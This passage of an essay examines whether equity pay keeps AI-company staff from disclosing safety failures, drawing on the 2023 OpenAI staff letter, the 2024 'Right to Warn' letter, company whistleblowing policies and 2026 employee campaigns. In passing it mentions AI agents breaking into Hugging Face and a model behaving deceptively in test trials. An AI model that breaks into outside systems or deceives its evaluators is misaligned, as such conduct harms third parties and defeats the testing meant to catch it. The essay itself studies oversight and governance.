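An employee's loss from disclosing a failure also depends on whether it would come out anyway. If there is a 50% chance that somebody else will reveal it, the expected loss from her own disclosure is only half of the fall in her shares' value, or $50,000. Hiding a fault may also lead to a far more expensive accident later, so an employee who can't sell her shares for two years has a financial reason to want it repaired. A large stake may therefore encourage her to raise a concern with her manager but discourage her from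 taking it to the press.

### Colleagues' money and what people come to believe

The calculation covers one person's wealth, but a fall in the share price hurts everyone who holds shares. Fore estimates that Anthropic's staff held $232 billion in equity at the listing, so a 2% fall would cost them about $4.6 billion in total. An employee with an average holding would lose about $880,000 of that, and her colleagues would lose the rest. Some of them may be friends who were counting on the next tender offer to buy a house. Even if she could accept her own loss, she might dread causing theirs.

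Giving the money away doesn't entirely remove this pressure. One Anthropic employee, who joined the discussion of Carlsmith's decision, had made a binding pledge to give half his equity to charity. He said he would want the company to prosper even if he owned nothing, because other staff had promised far larger sums to causes he cared about. The company also matches donations by relatively early employees three to one, on up to half their equity. If an early employee with $5 million in equity pledges half, and the company matches it in shares, charities can expect $10 million. A 2% fall in the share price would then cost the charities $200,000, twice what the employee's original holding would have lost. Someone who would be ashamed to stay quiet about a failure to protect her own money might find it easier to do so to protect money meant for charity.

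Holding shares can also help a critic. If she has the same equity as her colleagues, she can tell them that her warning will cost her money too, which may persuade them that she means it. This is an argument for paying safety staff in shares. The argument is strongest inside the company, where people know what she has to lose. Outsiders often suspect that warnings about powerful AI are a form of advertising, and would probably trust her more if she had no shares.

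A stake may also influence people long before they consider talking to a journalist. Safety tests often give ambiguous results. Suppose a model behaves deceptively in 3 of 200 trials. An evaluator could conclude that the model is dangerous, or that the trials were unrealistic. If $5 million of her wealth depends on a successful release, the second explanation may seem a little more convincing, and she may ask for less evidence before accepting it. She would then believe she had no failure to disclose, and would feel no conflict. Scholl relies on this possibility when he argues that even honorable people rationalize in ambiguous situations.

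The employee who had pledged half his equity doubted his shares affected him much. He could not remember ever thinking about them when he argued inside Anthropic for steps that would cost it money. He thought his friends, his status and his secure job distorted his judgment far more. Another participant objected that people are not aware of everything that influences them. That is true, but it would be equally true of someone whose shares had no effect. A company could learn more by giving the same ambiguous test results to evaluators with and without equity and comparing their conclusions.

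### The letter of November 2023

Money, friendship and belief were all involved when OpenAI's staff backed Sam Altman in November 2023. On Friday the 17th the board dismissed him as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By Monday most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Early that day, Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* reported that more than 500 of roughly 770 employees had signed. *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* later reported more than 730 signatures, or about 95% of the company.

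Many of the OpenAI employees who signed the open letter threatening to leave for Microsoft had a lot of money at stake. Fortune (2023) reported that a tender offer then under way would have valued the company at $86 billion. According to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*, Thrive Capital, the investment firm leading the offer, was pressing ahead on the assumption that Altman could be lured back. Staff who hoped to sell therefore had good reason to want him back. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), which summarized reporting by Business Insider, added that many did not much want to work at Microsoft because of its culture and because they might lose money by moving. On this reading, they signed to save the sale and never expected to leave.

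Financial motives don't easily explain why almost everyone signed. Recent recruits still under OpenAI's two-year bar on selling shares should have been unable to take part in the tender offer. They could still hope to gain later from a higher valuation, but they had less at stake that week than longer-serving colleagues. If money had been the main motive, more of them might have declined to sign, but at most about 40 people in the whole company declined.

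Loyalty and distrust of the board can explain why people who had nothing to sell signed. The signers attacked the board's competence, according to Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023). The board had given little explanation for dismissing a popular leader and appointed two interim chief executives in three days. PYMNTS reported that the second, Emmett Shear, said the board's handling of the dismissal had "seriously damaged our trust". Even Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in the board's decision, said he deeply regretted it and would do everything he could to reunite the company.

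Signing also carried little risk. Microsoft had promised all the signers jobs, and once several hundred people had signed, one more name made little difference to the outcome. Someone who didn't sign would have stood out among colleagues who were anxious about their leader, their jobs and their money. The letter is weak evidence that any one motive was decisive. Since it concerned who should run OpenAI, it also can't show that equity stops people from reporting a failed safety test. But it suggests how hard it would have been that weekend for an employee to say that the board might be right about Altman's candor.

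## The view that the danger is company control over the shares: the "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected to the ways a company could punish its critics, including through equity those critics had already earned. They did not object to pay in shares or mention what bad news might do to a share price. On this view, someone can hold a large stake and still speak freely, provided the company can't use the stake against her. The remedy is then fairly easy for companies, which can go on paying in shares if they give up some of their power over those shares.

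### The signers and their complaint

Seven people signed by name. Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI, Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda still worked at Google DeepMind. Six others signed anonymously, of whom four worked at OpenAI and two had left it. No current OpenAI employee signed by name, as one would expect if they feared retaliation. But the four were well under 1% of the staff, and many of their colleagues may have disagreed with the letter.

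Three of the best-known AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, represented Kokotajlo and ten others from OpenAI free of charge, according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #8*.

The signers argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have only weak duties to tell governments, and none to tell the public. Employees could disclose these dangers, but broad confidentiality agreements let them complain only to the company that might be at fault. The signers also thought ordinary whistleblower law would not help, because it protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks the signers had in mind were not yet illegal.

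Hilton gave an example, which Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, its own rules for testing models for dangerous abilities. If the company gave its testers too little time to test properly, it might break those rules without breaking any law. An employee who noticed could report it only to OpenAI.

The whistleblower lawyer Stephen Kohn thought the signers had more legal protection than they said. In Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* (2024), he pointed to exceptions in about 45 states, including California, that can protect a worker who warns the authorities of a possible catastrophe even if nobody has broken a law. But his point covers warnings to officials, and the signers also wanted to be able to warn the public.

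Nanda said he had nothing to warn about at Google DeepMind or at Anthropic, his former employer. He signed the letter partly to show that its demands applied to every leading AI company.

### The four principles

The signers asked AI companies to commit to four principles.

Under the first principle, a company promises not to make or enforce any agreement that bars criticism about risk, and not to punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". This was a response to OpenAI's exit papers, which had made keeping vested units conditional on a lifelong promise of silence. A company that accepted the principle would have to remove non-disparagement terms about risk from its contracts and stop enforcing those already signed. The letter makes no exception for mutual non-disparagement agreements, which OpenAI had kept in force in May.

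The second principle calls for a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent organization that has the right expertise. Many companies already had a hotline, but the signers wanted more because an employee who fears for her job needs to be able to check that the company can't identify her, and a hotline run by the company's own lawyers doesn't reach regulators or outside experts.

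The third principle is that companies should support a "culture of open criticism", in which current and former staff can take concerns about risk to the public as well as to the board, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property. This would require narrower confidentiality agreements. The definition of proprietary information in OpenAI's exit papers, for instance, could have covered almost anything an employee might want to discuss. Cases such as a failed safety test are harder, because a competitor might gain little from knowing that a model failed, but the details of the test could show how the model works. The signers did not say who should decide what staff could disclose in such cases.

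Under the fourth principle, which goes furthest, a company would promise not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risk "after other processes have failed". Employees should never release more than necessary, and they have to try an adequate anonymous process first if one exists. If there isn't one, they can go straight to the public, which gives a company that wants to keep its secrets a strong reason to create one. Saunders and Ziegler both defended the letter on these grounds.

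### What "any vested economic benefit" protects

Only the first principle mentions employees' money. The table applies it to the losses a critic with equity might face.

| What she might lose | Protection under the first principle |
|---|---|
| Vested shares, which the company cancels because of her criticism | Yes |
| A place in a tender offer, which the company refuses her because of her criticism | Probably |
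| Vested shares, which the company buys back cheaply because of her criticism | Probably |
| The chance to sell more, under a lower limit for all former staff | No |
| Unvested shares, after the company dismisses her | No |
| Part of the value of her shares, if the price falls | No |

Tender offers are the hardest item to settle. The signers probably meant to protect an employee's access to them. "Hindering" would be an odd word to choose if the signers had meant only cancellation, since cancelling shares does more than hinder their owner, and shares that she can't sell are of little benefit to her. But a company could argue that nobody has a vested right to take part, because each sale is a new invitation on new terms.

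Even on the broader reading, she would have to show that the company acted because of her criticism. In at least two tender offers before the letter, OpenAI let current employees sell up to $10 million in units but former employees only $2 million, according to CNBC reporting quoted by Mowshowitz. Someone who left with $5 million in units would have needed three offers to sell them all, while a current colleague could have done it in one. The limit applied to every former employee, so it did not punish anyone for speaking, but it kept people who had left dependent on the company for longer. Rippling, a software company, barred former staff who worked for competitors from selling and said it wanted to avoid sharing information with them. A similar rule at an AI developer could stop many of its critics from selling, even if the rule did not mention criticism.

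OpenAI's documents also let it buy back a former employee's units at any time for their "fair market value". Staff had told the tax authorities that their units had a fair market value of $0 when they received them, and some asked whether OpenAI could take the units for nothing. OpenAI said it had never required anyone to sell at $0.

Unvested equity is a larger gap. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, says the company dismissed him in 2024 because he sent the board a memo about poor security. OpenAI said the main reason was that he had leaked information. By Mowshowitz's account, he was just short of his vesting cliff and had close to $1 million in equity at stake. Even if Aschenbrenner is right about the motive, the first principle would not have protected that equity, because none of it had vested.

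The other principles address some of this. The third requires a company to "allow" people to voice concerns, which it could hardly claim to do if it dismissed them for it. The fourth rules out all retaliation, which would include a dismissal that makes someone lose her unvested shares, but it applies only to people who have shared confidential information publicly. The fourth principle also fills a gap in the protection of vested shares. The first principle protects critics, but a company might say that it was canceling someone's shares because she had leaked a document. According to Hilton, the agreements that OpenAI's staff signed on joining had once put their vested equity at risk if the company dismissed them for "cause", which included a breach of confidentiality. OpenAI had dropped that clause by the time of the letter.

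The value of the first principle depends on whether the employee has left the company. The hypothetical engineer in the previous section, who was still employed, faced an expected cost of about $850,000 for publicizing a failure. A promise that removed any risk of the shares being cancelled would lower this only to $700,000, because most of the cost came from the chance of dismissal.

Now suppose she has already left with $5 million in vested shares, so the company can no longer dismiss her. With the same 2% fall in the share price and 5% chance of cancellation, her expected cost is about $350,000, and the promise would remove $250,000 of it. The view that company control is the main danger therefore fits former employees much better than current ones. Eight of the thirteen signers were former employees.

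### Objections to the letter

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, accepted that whistleblowers needed some protection but called the letter a serious error. He argued that the fourth principle would give safety staff "carte blanche to make disclosures at will", and that confidential information from a leading AI company could be dangerous in the wrong hands. For example, a public warning that describes how a model helps with biological weapons might also teach a terrorist how to make them.

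He also worried about trust between safety researchers and product teams. By his account, staff at the leading companies had always been free to publicly discuss the risk of catastrophe, with their leaders' support, as long as they kept company secrets. He thought that if safety researchers claimed a right to publish confidential material whenever their conscience required it, product teams would stop inviting them to meetings. The people best placed to notice a problem would then hear about it later or not at all.

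Amanda Askell, who works at Anthropic, replied that colleagues there had sought out her ethical concerns before launches. She said they knew she might delay a launch, but they trusted her to be reasonable and did not want to go ahead if there was a serious problem. This is one person's experience at one company. It also only partly answers Achiam, because a product manager may welcome a colleague who objects in a meeting and still be wary of one who might later leak the discussion to the press.

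"Carte blanche" overstates what the signers asked for, since they accepted that people should use an adequate internal process first and release no more than necessary. But they did not say who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. Suppose an engineer reports a dangerous model through the anonymous channel, and the board studies her report and releases the model anyway. She may believe the process has failed, while the board believes it worked and she lost the argument. Achiam's fear is reasonable if the engineer's judgment settles the matter, but if the board's does, the fourth principle protects hardly anyone. An independent body could decide, and under the second principle such a body would receive reports, but the signers did not ask for it to rule on disclosure.

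European law offers a partial precedent. In an appendix to its policy on raising concerns, OpenAI tells staff in the European Union that the law may protect them if they go to the media after a report has brought no appropriate action in time. It may also do so if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger or that reporting to the authorities would expose them to retaliation. This is close to the letter's fourth principle, though it covers only breaches of EU law. A fair test of Achiam's prediction would be whether product teams in OpenAI's European offices trust their safety colleagues any less.

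Mowshowitz took a position between the two. He supported the first three principles but thought the fourth went too far, partly because he doubted that any company could credibly promise not to retaliate. He preferred that people break confidentiality only in extreme cases and accept the consequences. But he distinguished between dismissing someone, taking her equity and suing her, and thought it highly reasonable to ask that companies at least not sue or blacklist people who sound the alarm. A company could extend that idea to equity by promising never to touch the vested shares of an employee who leaks, while keeping the right to dismiss her. That would be easier to accept than the fourth principle, but our engineer would still face most of her expected loss.

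Requiring people to report internally first can expose them to retaliation. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), from a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, states that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission involved people who had first reported inside their company. A high figure is unsurprising because most whistleblowers report internally first, including about three quarters of those whose cases succeeded. The two percentages describe different groups, so they can't show how much riskier an internal report is. They do help to explain why the signers insisted that the internal process be anonymous.

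Other critics thought the letter said too little. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) noted that Kokotajlo made only one specific complaint in the New York Times article that accompanied the letter. He said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that the signers' agreements might have forbidden them to say more. That may well be true, but an outsider can't test it, because people with nothing to reveal would have written much the same letter.

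Juliette Powell, who teaches the ethics of AI at New York University, doubted that companies would agree to such terms and enforce them. She told TechRepublic that open letters from employees achieve little unless the public and the press also apply pressure. She was too pessimistic about the first principle, at least.

### What companies did about agreements and equity

On the day of the letter, OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), the company also pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and to a safety committee led by members of its board. It did not say whether it accepted the principles. A Google spokesman declined to comment.

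By then OpenAI had begun to release former staff from their non-disparagement agreements, but some of them found the release hard to interpret. An email freed Jeremy Schlatter, who worked there in 2017, from his promise not to criticize the company. But he had also promised not to reveal that the agreement existed, so he could not safely announce that he was free of it. He asked the company for permission, and it agreed. Many later employees got an email saying only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. Beth Barnes, another former employee, pointed out that her agreement could be changed only in a document signed by both sides, which left the legal force of an email unclear.

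Anthropic had started removing non-disparagement terms from its own contracts on 1 June, three days before the letter, so the scandal at OpenAI is a more likely cause than the letter. McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote on an internet forum that the company had put these terms in its severance agreements by default, and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said that anyone who had signed the terms was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

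He also said he regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Former staff disputed this, and one replied to McCandlish that their agreement had explicitly forbidden them to discuss its existence or terms, though Anthropic had since released them from it. So Anthropic had also used secret agreements to keep people silent, but it offered severance pay in exchange and did not threaten shares that people already owned. A departing employee who refused to sign would have lost only the severance.

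Companies described their later terms in a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. The institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) reproduces their answers. OpenAI said that it had no non-disparagement clauses except in mutual agreements, but that its confidentiality clauses could affect "some forms of public disclosure". Google DeepMind said its clauses limited only public disclosure. Anthropic said it had no restrictions that could deter people from disclosing safety concerns. It presumably still protects its trade secrets like any other technology company, so it probably meant that it doesn't regard the rules protecting them as a deterrent.

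OpenAI has therefore met most of the first principle, apart from the mutual agreements. In May 2024, before the letter, it promised not to cancel vested units. The signers did not obtain that promise, but they may have made it harder for the company to break.

### Policies on raising concerns

In October 2024 OpenAI became the first leading AI developer to publish its policy on raising concerns, a three-page document that critics found thin. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* noted that reports went through the company's legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them, and that most staff could lose lucrative future payouts if OpenAI fired them.

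A much longer version followed in January 2026. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), staff can report safety concerns anonymously through an "Integrity Line", which the compliance team manages. OpenAI says it can't use the line's metadata to identify anyone. The compliance team may pass a concern to senior leaders or to the board's safety committee. Staff can also go to a government agency at any time without telling the company.

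This satisfies much of the second principle. However, employees still have to trust OpenAI to keep their reports anonymous, and in a small team the content of a report may be enough to identify its author. The compliance team also decides whether the board hears about a safety concern, and the policy does not provide for the independent expert organization that the signers wanted.

Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. It covers breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on the precautions that more capable models require. Other kinds of misconduct fall under policies that Anthropic had not published. Staff can report anonymously through an outside provider's system. Reports go to the executive in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that executive. According to AIWI, Anthropic was the first leading AI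 company to commit publicly to monitoring how well its reporting system works.

It is harder to tell whether any company has the open culture that the third principle describes. OpenAI promises to protect "good faith internal discussion", which does not cover public discussion. In October 2025 Achiam, by then its head of mission alignment, responded publicly to accusations that OpenAI had tried to intimidate a small nonprofit. He began by saying this was "possibly a risk to my whole career", according to Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025). In 2024 he had said that people at OpenAI could voice their worries freely if they kept its secrets. His later remark suggests that he was less sure of this when the worry was about OpenAI's own conduct, although he still spoke publicly.

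AIWI's anonymous survey of people at AI companies found some of the same caution. One person quoted in AIWI's *AI Companies* expected official reports to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Another felt uncomfortable even asking about the rules. AIWI gives no figures for how common these views are.

None of the three companies has publicly adopted the fourth principle as written. OpenAI's policy lists "media leaks" as misconduct that staff should report. When it published the policy, OpenAI (2026) added that current and former employees were still forbidden to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures, and cited national security as a reason.

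The Future of Life Institute's survey asked companies whether they protected staff who went to outsiders, such as regulators, accredited journalists or civil society groups, when internal channels had failed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all chose the answer "Full". But OpenAI added a note that its policy specifically protected disclosures to government agencies, so an engineer who took the answer "Full" as permission to call a journalist could be making an expensive mistake. xAI said it protected only reports to a competent regulator.

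### How things stand in 2026

In July 2025 AIWI and more than 35 other signatories began a campaign for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. It argued that such policies contain no trade secrets, and that staff can't judge whether a channel is safe if outside experts have never examined it. It also asked companies to publish results, such as how many reports they receive and how many whistleblowers later leave. One AI company, which AIWI's founder declined to name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter. Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, did not answer Transformer's questions about publishing their policies.

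By late January 2026, OpenAI had published its full policy and Anthropic part of its own, while Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta had published nothing, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). Google DeepMind had told the Future of Life Institute that its policy was public, citing Google's general code of conduct, but the institute did not count that as publishing a policy. The institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) still scored Google highest, at 4.9 out of 10, followed by OpenAI at 4.8, Anthropic at 4.7, Meta at 2.2 and xAI at 1.0. Google's score presumably relies in part on the company's own description of rules that outsiders can't read. The scores predate Anthropic's publication and OpenAI's revision.

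OpenAI's revised policy does not mention equity, but it gives some protection to employees who hold shares. It defines retaliation as "any adverse action" against someone for using their rights under the policy, which is broad enough to include canceling a current employee's shares or keeping her out of a tender offer. In the survey, OpenAI confirmed that a cut in pay or benefits would count. However, the policy covers only reports to the company and to the authorities, so it doesn't protect an employee who criticizes OpenAI in a newspaper.

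Former employees have even less protection. OpenAI extends the policy to them only where EU law requires it, although they are the people the first principle would help most. A former engineer in California who still holds OpenAI shares must rely on the company's separate promises about vested equity and on whatever protection the law gives her.

AIWI also warns that an internal policy creates no enforceable right unless it expressly says so, and it found no binding language in OpenAI's policy. An engineer whom OpenAI dismissed for making a safety report might therefore be unable to sue over the broken promise. In September 2024, three months after signing the letter to the companies, Saunders asked the US Senate to give insiders a clear point of contact and legal protection (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024).

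## The view that shares are not the main obstacle

On this view, most of the silence at AI companies has causes other than equity. If an AI developer paid its staff entirely in cash, an engineer who knew that it had hidden a failed safety test might still say nothing, even though neither she nor her friends at work had shares to lose. She would have promised to keep the company's secrets, she would want to work in the industry again, and she might think her employer was more careful than its competitors. The Anthropic employee who had pledged half his shares to charity said something similar: friends, status and a secure job distorted his judgment far more than his equity did.

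Events in 2026 seem to support him. Staff at the leading developers held shares worth more than ever, yet many publicly opposed their leaders over politics and military contracts, and more than a thousand signed a letter about the pace of AI development.

### Reasons for silence that would remain without shares

An engineer on a cash salary owes the same duty of confidentiality as a colleague with shares. If she gives test results to a newspaper, the company can dismiss and sue her. Unclear rules can also deter her from conversations that the company would have allowed. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight bodies that OpenAI had been writing its policies for that investigation as it went along.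 If conduct that was normal last month can now get people dismissed, they wrote, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". OpenAI said the three had clearly violated its policies for handling information, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

In their four-page letter, they say colleagues are afraid to speak because of rumors, unclear rules and the sudden dismissals. The letter does not mention equity. This omission is only weak evidence that equity didn't matter, since people who want to persuade a safety committee have little reason to bring up money.

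Switching from shares to cash would not remove employees' fear for their careers either. Few companies build the most capable models, and they may all refuse to hire an engineer with a reputation for leaking. If she earns $1 million a year in cash and could earn $300,000 in another industry, each year outside AI costs her $700,000. A 20% chance of ten such years has an expected cost of $1.4 million, more than the $850,000 faced by the engineer with $5 million in equity in the earlier example.

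Unvested shares are in a sense future pay, and a cash bonus due over four years would also lapse on dismissal. But shares can grow in value, unlike the bonus. An engineer who joined with $2 million in shares and is halfway through a four-year vesting schedule has $1 million left to vest at the original price. If the price has risen tenfold, she would lose $10 million by leaving, and few employers would replace that. At companies that have grown as fast as OpenAI and Anthropic, equity therefore makes dismissal much more frightening than an ordinary salary would.

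Belief in the mission can keep people quiet for reasons unrelated to money. Someone who thinks powerful AI is coming anyway, and that her employer is the most careful company building it, may fear a scandal would help a more reckless competitor. Publicity can also spoil a quieter attempt to fix a problem. In September 2026 the news site The Information reported security concerns about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model. Korbak and his co-authors denied leaking the story and said it had undermined their efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits for models whose reasoning people can't monitor. But belief in the mission can also lead people to speak out. The three called OpenAI's mission "central to our lives" and urged their former colleagues to keep holding the company to it.

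An employee may also doubt that she has found anything serious. She usually sees only part of a system, and may assume that someone with more information has already looked into the problem. Even specialists disagree widely about the largest dangers. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes Nate Soares, who runs an AI risk research institute, describing experts as split between those who see a 2–20% chance that AI will destroy civilization and those who put it above 90%. Two evaluators with such different views could disagree about whether an odd test result was worth reporting, regardless of what shares they owned.

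An October 2026 survey appeared to measure these fears. In *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, Mousicos (2026) reported that 82% of AI workers had stayed silent about safety. The figure came from the blog of Movchan Agency, which had produced the survey. The question covered any "safety, capability, or accuracy" concern that felt professionally risky to raise, so the 82% would include someone who once let an inflated accuracy figure pass in a meeting. Mousicos gives no sample size, and "AI workers" could include people outside the leading developers. The survey looks like marketing and doesn't show what happens at OpenAI or Anthropic. Even if it were reliable, it would not support the view that shares are not the main obstacle, because 40% of those asked why they stayed silent named fear of losing equity or vesting, almost as many as the 42% who feared blacklisting.

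### Whether owners want faults found early

Shares can also give an employee a reason to speak up, because owners gain when the company repairs a fault before it causes an expensive accident. Suppose a fault has a 20% chance of causing an accident that would cut the company's value by 30%, and repairing it would delay a release and reduce that value by 1%. The repair avoids an expected loss of 6%, so it leaves owners 5% better off. An engineer with $5 million in equity would gain an expected $250,000 by persuading her manager to fix the fault, while a colleague on a fixed salary would gain only if the accident would have put him out of work.

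If her manager refuses, she could still gain financially by going to the press. A newspaper story that lowered the company's value by 2% but forced it to make the repair would leave her 3%, or $150,000, better off. But in the earlier example, the risk of dismissal alone had an expected cost of $600,000. She would bear that risk by herself, while every shareholder would benefit from the repair.

Mowshowitz makes a similar argument about companies. He thinks that shifting resources into safety work would be "selfishly good for the individual labs", partly because he expects it to increase sales. But he also thinks they all invest far too little in it. If owners clearly stood to gain, they would probably have corrected this already. They may be misjudging the risk, or fear falling behind a competitor while they fix problems.

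They may also be judging their own interests correctly, because much of the harm from an AI failure falls on other people. OpenAI's valuation rose in the months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, so its shareholders may have had little financial reason to wish someone had raised the alarm beforehand. The gap between shareholders' losses and everyone else's would be even wider in a catastrophe, because shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, however much other people lose. The argument that owners want problems fixed early is therefore more convincing for faults that would drive away customers than for the dangers that most worry safety researchers.

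### Staff who can afford to speak

Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that researchers are so scarce that competition for them has pushed the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. They also have favorable vesting schedules and loose rules about what they can post online. An OpenAI investor told her that AI chief executives have to put safety first and embrace regulation if they want to keep them. Such a researcher can criticize her company knowing that it needs her and that a competitor would probably hire her if she were fired.

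An employee's wealth protects her only if she holds much of it outside the company. Someone whose millions are all in shares she can't yet sell has little of this protection.

Curi calls the most influential researchers a "small cadre", and companies can replace a junior evaluator or a program manager far more easily than one of them. The people who run safety tests and read the logs, and so might discover a failure, are often not the ones competitors are trying to poach.

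### Campaigns against the company's own policy

The first campaigns of 2026 concerned military contracts. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) reported that in February two coalitions of workers, including employees of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, asked their companies to deny the Pentagon unrestricted use of AI, as Anthropic had done. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief in March supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the government.

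These people were helping a competitor, which is hard to explain if they cared mainly about the value of their own shares. However, they argued that the government's blacklisting of Anthropic threatened the whole American AI industry, so they may have seen no conflict between helping Anthropic and protecting their shares. By early May, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon had nevertheless all agreed to contracts of the kind the workers opposed, according to Fortune (2026), and Google DeepMind's British staff were trying to form the first union at a leading AI developer.

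OpenAI's staff had more success against their president, Greg Brockman. He and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political committee that campaigns against candidates who favor stricter AI regulation, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). Some researchers criticized the group openly. Part of the argument took place in internal Slack messages, which Lovely obtained for *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (2026). Colleagues and managers could see who had written the messages, but the public could not. On 1 June, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave staff a preview of a blog post on the company's approach to AI policy and politics.

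*OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that some OpenAI employees had also donated their own money to the political side that Anthropic favored. Public records list the names and employers of people who give more than $200 to federal campaigns, so this protest was not anonymous. By the end of September, Brockman had dropped his plan to give another $25 million.

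OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California. Researchers told Curi they had helped bring about this change. An OpenAI spokesperson attributed it to what the company was seeing in its own technology, and people close to the AI companies told her that executives were also responding to a public backlash. The staff probably had some influence, but Brockman's withdrawal is better evidence of it than OpenAI's support for the bills.

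The episode counts against the idea that equity makes staff defend whatever is good for the share price. Looser regulation would presumably have made OpenAI more valuable, and these employees worked against it. But the donation they were arguing about was already public, so nobody had to reveal a secret, and a story about Brockman's politics was unlikely to frighten investors.

### The letter of July 2026

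On 28 July staff at the leading AI developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI companies might soon automate their own research and lose control of the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" this work, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) made that day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatures, 867 named and 267 anonymous. Of these, 533 came from Anthropic's staff, 330 from OpenAI's, 191 from Google's and 62 from Meta's. The total soon reached 1,324, according to the software developer Simon Willison, and Korbak and his co-authors put the number from OpenAI at 394.

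Only four current OpenAI employees signed the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024, all anonymously. By 2026, the company's valuation had risen about tenfold since late 2023. If the size of their stakes were the main thing keeping employees quiet, fewer should have been willing to sign in 2026.

Comparing companies also suggests that shares are not the main obstacle. Mowshowitz quotes a calculation that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the evening of 28 July, against 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google. These percentages are rough because they rely on LinkedIn's employee counts, and its count of 10,473 for OpenAI is more than twice the company's workforce in 2025. Even so, Anthropic's staff were the most likely to sign, despite having enormous holdings that few of them could freely sell. Google's staff were the least likely, even though Google's shares trade every day and depend much less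 on AI safety than Anthropic's do.

The most likely explanation is that Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI, and that its leaders agreed with the letter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both companies endorsed it. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Joshua Achiam, who had called the 2024 letter a serious error, signed this one. An employee who signed was agreeing with her employer, so she put neither her job nor her shares at much risk.

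Nearly a quarter of the signers still withheld their names, including some at Anthropic. Those at Anthropic can hardly have feared that the company would punish them for agreeing with its chief executive. They may have worried about online abuse or future employers, or wanted privacy. For them, at least, something other than equity was enough to discourage a very mild form of speech.

The letter was deliberately mild. Mowshowitz admired the wording because people could sign it without believing that AI development should slow down now, or that the danger was extreme. Soares thought it was "softpedaling". The signers named no company and described no failure, so the letter does not show whether equity stops people from disclosing failures. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they investigated problems, partly in response to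 researchers' concerns. The Hugging Face break-in had also happened in July, so it is hard to say how much the letter contributed.

### Safety in numbers

People who act together also run much less risk than someone who acts alone. Suppose a company retaliates against a letter by dismissing three of the 394 employees who signed it, chosen at random. Each signer has a less than 1% chance of dismissal. A signer with $2 million in unvested shares faces an expected loss of about $15,000, compared with $600,000 for the engineer who went to a newspaper alone. One extra signature also has almost no effect on the share price, whereas a lone source may be the only reason that bad news comes out.

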